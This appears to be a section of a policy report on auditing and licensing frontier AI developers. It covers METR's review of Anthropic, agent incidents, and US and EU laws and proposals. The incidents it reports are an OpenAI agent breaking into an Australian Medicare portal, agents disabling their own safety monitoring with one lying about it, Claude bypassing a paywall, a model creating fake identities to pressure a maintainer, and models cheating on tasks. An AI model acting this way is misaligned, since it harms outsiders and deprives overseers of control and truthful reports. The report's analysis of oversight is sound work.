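METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its frontier safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

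METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not include this kind of disclosure.

Developers may redact less when the subject is less useful to competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The speed of a company's research is more commercially sensitive, so an AI regulator would probably need legal powers to see evidence about it, even if the regulator never published that evidence.

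Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment for the November assessment, so METR depended on Anthropic less than the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants that hired and paid them. But Anthropic decides whether METR can do another assessment, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the METR team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

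Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since METR could not compel Anthropic to complete the check of its computing power. The concern about independence is less convincing after November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question.

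In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best outside assessments of AI companies reached only the lowest of their four assurance levels. The second level requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says. METR's November assessment moved toward that level, but most of its evidence still came from Anthropic's own records and staff, so it could not have ruled out deliberate deception.

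### What METR corrected

METR (2026) had already argued that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was an internal survey of how employees used Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The disagreement about the August report was over how Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures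 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how uncertain the company was. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

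In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models instead of what it had observed from current ones.

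This is useful evidence for organisational assessment because METR found the problem by comparing the company's public statement with its private analysis. No test of a model would have revealed the difference, and the evaluators had to understand the subject well enough to recognise that it mattered.

Anthropic identified another problem itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but for eleven months its safeguards had been weaker than it believed.

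### OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is one of the best documented because the government released its correspondence.

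OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

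OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The company took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. Services Australia's staff read the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office found out about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

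According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI later named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

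The two delays had different causes. OpenAI apparently had no alarm that made staff act when an agent broke into a government server, and a reliable one may be technically difficult to build. Once OpenAI had found the breach, it only had to decide to report it. An auditor could have checked in advance whether OpenAI had a deadline for warning outsiders, like the FAA's 48-hour rule for organisational changes, and a named person responsible for warning them.

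In two more recent cases, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had already found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

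Anthropic's models have misbehaved too. During an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked, to get aggregate vote counts from the US state of Georgia. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic told Australia's AI inquiry that it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorised interactions with government systems there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

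OpenAI may have a long list of incidents because it searched harder and published more than its competitors, so the list does not show that it is less careful. To compare developers fairly, an outsider would need to know how many runs each developer examined, how it searched them and what it decided not to publish.

### A resignation at OpenAI

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

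This is one person's opinion, and someone who resigns in protest may be unusually critical. But Robinson's job would have let him see the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it published better than most employees could. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a company can strengthen its controls while its culture gets worse. An independent assessor could interview current and former employees, and ask OpenAI for examples of releases it delayed for safety reasons.

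An aviation regulator might also have had a formal reason to ask questions, since EASA must approve a change of safety manager. Robinson may not have held an equivalent position, but a licence could require AI developers to report the departure of anyone who signs or leads their safety reports.

### Whether any certificate covered these failures

Most of these failures happened while the company held at least one certificate or audit report. For example, OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, which includes the day of the Medicare breach. However, OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed the websites during internal training and evaluation, activities that its list of certified products does not mention.

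| Failure | Closest certificate or report | Whether it appears to cover the failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | SOC 2 Type 2 | No. The report is about business products and customers' data, not what an internal agent does to an outsider |
| OpenAI takes four weeks to report the breach | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Probably not. Auditors may have checked how OpenAI handles incidents in its products, but this incident happened elsewhere |
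| OpenAI's agents weaken its monitoring | SOC 2 and FedRAMP | Only if the agents could alter a service within the certified scope |
| A senior employee calls OpenAI's culture "broken" | None | No. None of OpenAI's confirmed certificates assesses safety culture |
| Anthropic's classifiers have an eleven-month gap | ISO/IEC 42001 | Possibly, if the filters were among the controls the auditors examined |
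| Anthropic's public report leaves out its uncertainty about acceleration | ISO/IEC 42001 | Unknown. Anthropic has not said that its auditors compare its public and private reports |

The accountant's opinion on OpenAI could therefore be correct even though one of the company's agents broke into a government system during the same year. The break-in is a reason not to treat the accountant's report as evidence of OpenAI's overall safety.

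The classifier gap is a better test of certification, because filters on a commercial product are more likely to fall within the scope of Anthropic's certificate. Auditors normally visit once a year, so an eleven-month gap could open after one visit and close before the next. Even if the gap overlapped with a visit, the auditors might have confirmed that Anthropic had a filtering procedure without checking that every request went through the filter. An automated check that sent a known dangerous request through each route every day would have been more likely than an annual audit to find the gap.

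A wider scope might not have prevented the Medicare breach. An auditor of OpenAI's internal testing could have asked which agents had internet access, what stopped them from entering other people's systems and who would notice if they did. Those questions would probably have exposed weak monitoring, but the auditor would have needed to anticipate this kind of misbehaviour.

### How much two Google models differed

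If a well-managed company reliably produces safe models, models from the same company should behave fairly similarly. Gray Swan, a security start-up, published test results in December 2026 that allow a rough check of this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
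| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models were 55 percentage points apart, far more than Gemini 4 Neon was from the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, which would be almost five times its standard error even if the 25 scenarios provided only 25 independent tests of each model.

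Knowing the developer would have made predictions worse in this case. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 63% of runs, and Google's other model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8%. The average of the four models other than Flash was 16%, which would have been a slightly better guess for Flash than Neon's rate. The average of the four models other than Neon was 30%, which would have been a much better guess for Neon than Flash's rate.

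Two models are very little evidence, and these two differ in more than their cheating rates. Google uses the name "Flash" for smaller models that are faster and cheaper to run. A less capable model may fail more often at doing a task honestly, which would give it more opportunities to cheat. Google may also have put less effort into training the cheaper model to behave well in long tasks, if it expected people to use it mainly for quick answers.

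Age could matter too. Judging by its version number, Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation, and Google may have improved its training since then. If so, a certificate based on Google's current methods might be a reasonable guide to its next model but a poor one to older models that people still use. If size or purpose is the main reason, the problem would recur with each generation, because developers sell cheap models alongside their best ones.

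Gray Swan could separate these explanations by testing a large and a small model of the same generation from each developer. The low rates for OpenAI and Anthropic may partly reflect which of their models appear in the table, and their cheaper models might cheat as often as Google's does.

Cheating rates are also an incomplete measure of danger. A highly capable model that cheats in 8% of runs could do more damage than a weaker one that cheats in 63%, particularly if it hides its cheating better. A responsible company might knowingly release a less reliable model for uses where mistakes do little harm.

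A weaker version of the premise could still be true. Good management might improve all of a company's models but leave large differences between them. A customer choosing between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would then still need test results for each, because a certificate for Google would apply equally to both.

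## Laws and proposals that would examine the whole developer

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires a frontier developer to hold a certificate or licence. Existing laws mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Several proposals would send auditors into developers' offices or let a government stop their work.

### What three American states require

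California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but the company decides how much of either it needs. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework.

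This makes a developer's promises enforceable, but the developer still writes them, and a vague promise is as hard for a prosecutor to enforce as for an auditor to check.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary of her proposal to strengthen SB 53, says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about models escaping control therefore comes from voluntary company disclosures.

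Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to collect evidence. AI changes so fast that detailed rules might be wrong, so the law lets companies design their own risk management and lets the government check their claims. They accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate developers and should make sure the government hears about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the restriction on releases and brought the law much closer to California's. New York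 kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois has also enacted a framework law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* included third-party audits of large frontier developers, but it may not be the bill that became law. Such a provision can easily be removed before a governor signs a bill, as New York's amendments show.

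### California's certified auditors

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to review AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and reporting, from 2029.

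Neither law requires anyone to audit a developer (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California will therefore certify auditors and let developers decide whether to hire them. Hiring one gives a developer some legal benefit, because a court can treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues over harm from the developer's AI. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set its criteria for certifying auditors.

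This incentive could attract both careful developers and those that most expect to be sued. The chemical industry's voluntary scheme attracted companies that polluted more than expected, so a developer's decision to volunteer for an audit would be weak evidence that it is careful.

### Europe's code of practice and quality standard

The EU AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Signing commits a company to the code but does not certify the company, because no one has to examine it first.

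Most of the chapter concerns models. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, and normally has outside evaluators test the model. But one commitment covers the company's organisation. The signatory must make particular people responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for providing assurance that the whole arrangement works, and must give them enough staff, money and information.

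The same commitment requires a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include leaders who set an example, employees who can challenge decisions, and pay that does not encourage excessive risk. Another sign is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The survey criterion is unusually specific for a legal text on culture, though a company that runs its own survey can easily inflate the results.

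Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law, whether or not a company signed the code. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

European standards bodies also published EN 18286, a quality management standard under the AI Act, in July 2026. It is closer to a basis for certification because it sets requirements for a provider's management system that an auditor can check. However, it supports the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not its rules for general-purpose models. A frontier developer could therefore follow EN 18286 for a hiring product without applying it to the training of the underlying model.

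### The FRONTIER Act's audits and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed American proposal for examining whole developers. It sorts them into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. The Commerce Department official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the law could fail to cover dangerous models that need less computing power.

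Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would report on whether the company had substantially complied with the framework, and on its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough authority. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The audit would be much broader than the usual SOC 2 report, but it would mainly test whether a company does what its framework says.

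A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Three features address weaknesses in existing certificates:

- The verifier would examine the company's internal use of its models as well as the models it releases.
- It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
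- If it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell both of them.

The weakest part of the scheme is its definition of "acceptable" risk. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths, and medical research using it is expected to save 200 lives. If these were the only effects, the model could pass. But no one can estimate such figures reliably, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

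The bill would also prohibit a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The main power to stop a developer would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

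LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill since it went to committee in July. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says it would create a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. An earlier federal draft could have overridden all three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

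### Evaluators inside the company

California may place evaluators inside AI developers. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

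Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders.

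An evaluator embedded in an AI company would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who saw signs of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for years without knowing what they meant. The evaluator would therefore need specialists to consult and the authority to ask awkward questions before anything had gone wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), who supports AB 1, writes in *RTFB* that it would also cover smaller models than SB 53 does, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, would set minimum spending on safety and limit the share of computing power that developers could use for AI research. It would therefore require the kind of priority that METR had hoped to check at Anthropic.

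California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so AB 1 would probably not apply until 2028 unless it passed as an urgent measure, which requires a two-thirds vote.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of developers | Power to stop a developer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
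| SB 813 (California) | Enacted; criteria for verifiers due in May 2027 | Nothing; audits are voluntary | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary; the law behind it is enforceable | Disclosure to regulators, model tests and internal governance | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| EN 18286 (EU) | Published | A management system for high-risk AI | Not by itself |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | In committee | Disclosure, yearly audits and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | Yes, by emergency order |
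| AB 1 (California) | Introduced | Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Yes, by emergency order |

None of these schemes would, like a nuclear licence, require a developer to prove its competence before starting work. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to certifying a developer, because its verifiers would sign an opinion on whether the developer had responded adequately to their recommendations. Governments may already be stopping some releases less formally. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, states that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria, but Newsom says the president has left regulation to the companies.

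### How much assurance an audit can provide

A law can require an audit without specifying how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, defined by how confident an auditor can be given their time and access. Audits at the higher levels cost more because they take more of the auditor's and the company's time.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could detect | What could escape |
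|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its API, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that testing brings out, and honest mistakes about that system | Problems elsewhere in the company, and deception |
| 2, moderate | Months, at least | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases and staff in several departments | Internal tests that staff did not run as described, and gaps between policy and practice | Careful deception |
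| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception | The best-hidden deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Any deception large enough to matter | Small errors |

The higher levels cover more of the company, which reduces the risk of judging the whole company by one well-behaved model. At the second level, for instance, an auditor would compare release checklists and records of disputed decisions with what employees say happens in practice. The auditor would also develop statistical "signatures" of models to confirm that the company was running the model it had submitted for audit.

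In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was already achievable. They expected the second to be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. By December, no published audit appears to have met all the requirements of the second level. METR's November assessment of Anthropic met some of them, but it measured the speed of the company's research instead of auditing its safety as a whole. Reaching the two highest levels still requires research on how to detect deception.

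The FRONTIER Act could provide much of the access that the second level needs, since it would require developers to hand over any information "reasonably necessary" for an assessment. But even auditors with a legal right to inspect every model would still lack some necessary methods, such as a way to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming in tests.

### Internal auditors, private verifiers and government examiners

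Some proposals would begin with auditors who work for the developer. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should have internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report to the board, as is common in large companies. These auditors could find weaknesses in risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett calls setting up such a team an obvious step, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

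Internal auditors know the company well and do not have to negotiate for access every year. But at the Millstone nuclear plant, internal auditors found many of the problems and managers did not fix them. An internal audit team at an AI developer would be more useful if a regulator could read its findings and check how the company had dealt with earlier ones.

ARI would have government examiners assess developers at first, because it thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. It separates two judgements that a single audit can easily confuse: whether a developer follows its safety framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets a federal minimum (adequacy). ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy.

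The most important difference between the two plans is that the FRONTIER Act would also let private verifiers judge adequacy. ARI's approach seems better in principle, because how much catastrophic risk the public should bear is a political question as well as a technical one. In practice, it depends on the government hiring enough experts. The FAA delegated much of its work to Boeing's employees partly because it could not hire enough of its own.

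ARI's plan would introduce private verifiers in stages. At first the government would conduct every examination. Later, both the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would examine each area of risk. In the final stage, two private verifiers would do this, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. If verifiers chosen by developers regularly found fewer problems, the regulator would have evidence that they were too lenient. The government would still conduct some examinations so that its staff did not lose their skills.

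### Who pays, what they see and who checks them

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Conduct or documents | Model tests | What happens on failure | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer, for outside evaluators; the Commission does its own checks | Mostly documents | Yes | Fines, restriction or recall | No accreditation scheme for evaluators |
| SB 813 | Developer | Depends on the verifier | Within the verifier's role | Recommendations | The state designates verifiers |
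| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Records, staff and systems | Not required | Published findings and possible fines | No licence needed |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Developer | Continuing assessment | Depends on the verifier's approved methods | Corrective action, fines or an emergency order | Commerce Department |
| AB 1 | The state assigns the evaluator | Evaluator works inside the company | Developer assesses risks before use | Penalties or an emergency order | The state |
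| ARI's blueprint | Government at first, then partly the developer | Standing team of examiners | Yes | Penalties or an emergency order | Government inspects verifiers' work |

The FRONTIER Act is weakest on payment. The fee for an annual audit could not depend on the result, and the auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and auditors in Gujarat submitted false readings under a similar arrangement. The bill's rules on verifiers also would not stop a developer from replacing a strict one, though later regulations might.

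The bill does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have unacceptable risks, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Whether this is enough depends on how often anyone would discover those risks. Suppose a verifier has four clients that pay equal fees. If it writes a harsh report on one of them, it has a 20% chance of losing that client, and if it writes a lenient one, it has a 2% chance of losing its licence and all four clients. On average the harsh report costs it 20% of one client's fee and the lenient report 8%, so it still earns more by being lenient. That would change if the chance of losing the licence rose above 5%. The government could raise that chance by ordering repeat assessments, which the bill allows at any time.

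The threat of a lawsuit would put little extra pressure on licensed verifiers. The bill would protect them from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A Paris court held PIP's certifier liable for negligence, but negligence would not be enough under the bill. Firms may need some protection before they agree to do the work, since claims from a single catastrophe could bankrupt them, but that protection makes the regulator's own checks more important.

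Schemes that combine company inspections with model tests can also catch more failures, because each method can expose some that the other would miss. As ARI points out, a model test can reveal a dangerous capability that the developer has not responded to, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran its tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The FRONTIER Act would split this role between the Commerce Department, which would license verifiers, and Congress's investigative office, GAO, which would report each year on the verifiers' independence. The bill's annual auditors would need relevant expertise but no licence, so no one would routinely check their work.

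### Objections about cost, secrecy and capture

Industry critics opposed similar provisions in the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

Audit fees alone are probably not a strong objection for the biggest companies. Suppose an audit cost $1 million. A developer that just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the audit would cost 0.03% of that. For a company at AB 1's threshold of $100 million a year, the same audit would cost 1%. A delayed release or weeks of senior researchers' time could cost far more than the auditor.

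A more serious concern is that an auditor with deep access could leak research that competitors or foreign governments want. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on site. Developers could redact published reports, but they would have to describe and justify what they removed, and officials could challenge redactions of a verifier's report that seemed too broad. These rules would have made METR's November assessment easier to trust, because someone outside Anthropic could have reviewed the redactions.

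Confidentiality rules also have to let outsiders check auditors' work. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a 2025 version of California's register would have let auditors share a client's information with government inquiries and with organisations that review the quality of audits. Without exceptions like these, reviewers could not compare an auditor's reports to see whether they all came from the same template.

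The developers do not share a common position. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Mowshowitz lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed AB 1, but they were speaking for themselves. Moses expects companies to resist giving the government power to shut down their models.

Some critics fear that rules for frontier developers will protect those companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 would disadvantage the leading companies, because the bills' main restrictions would apply only to them. That is a reasonable answer about competition, but developers could also gain influence over the people who examine them. The expert community is small, and its members change employers often. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined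 the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A third, Dean Ball, an adviser who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier AI by company, has joined OpenAI.

None of these moves is improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the companies. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. This would reduce the conflict of interest but make auditors harder to recruit just as demand increases. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).
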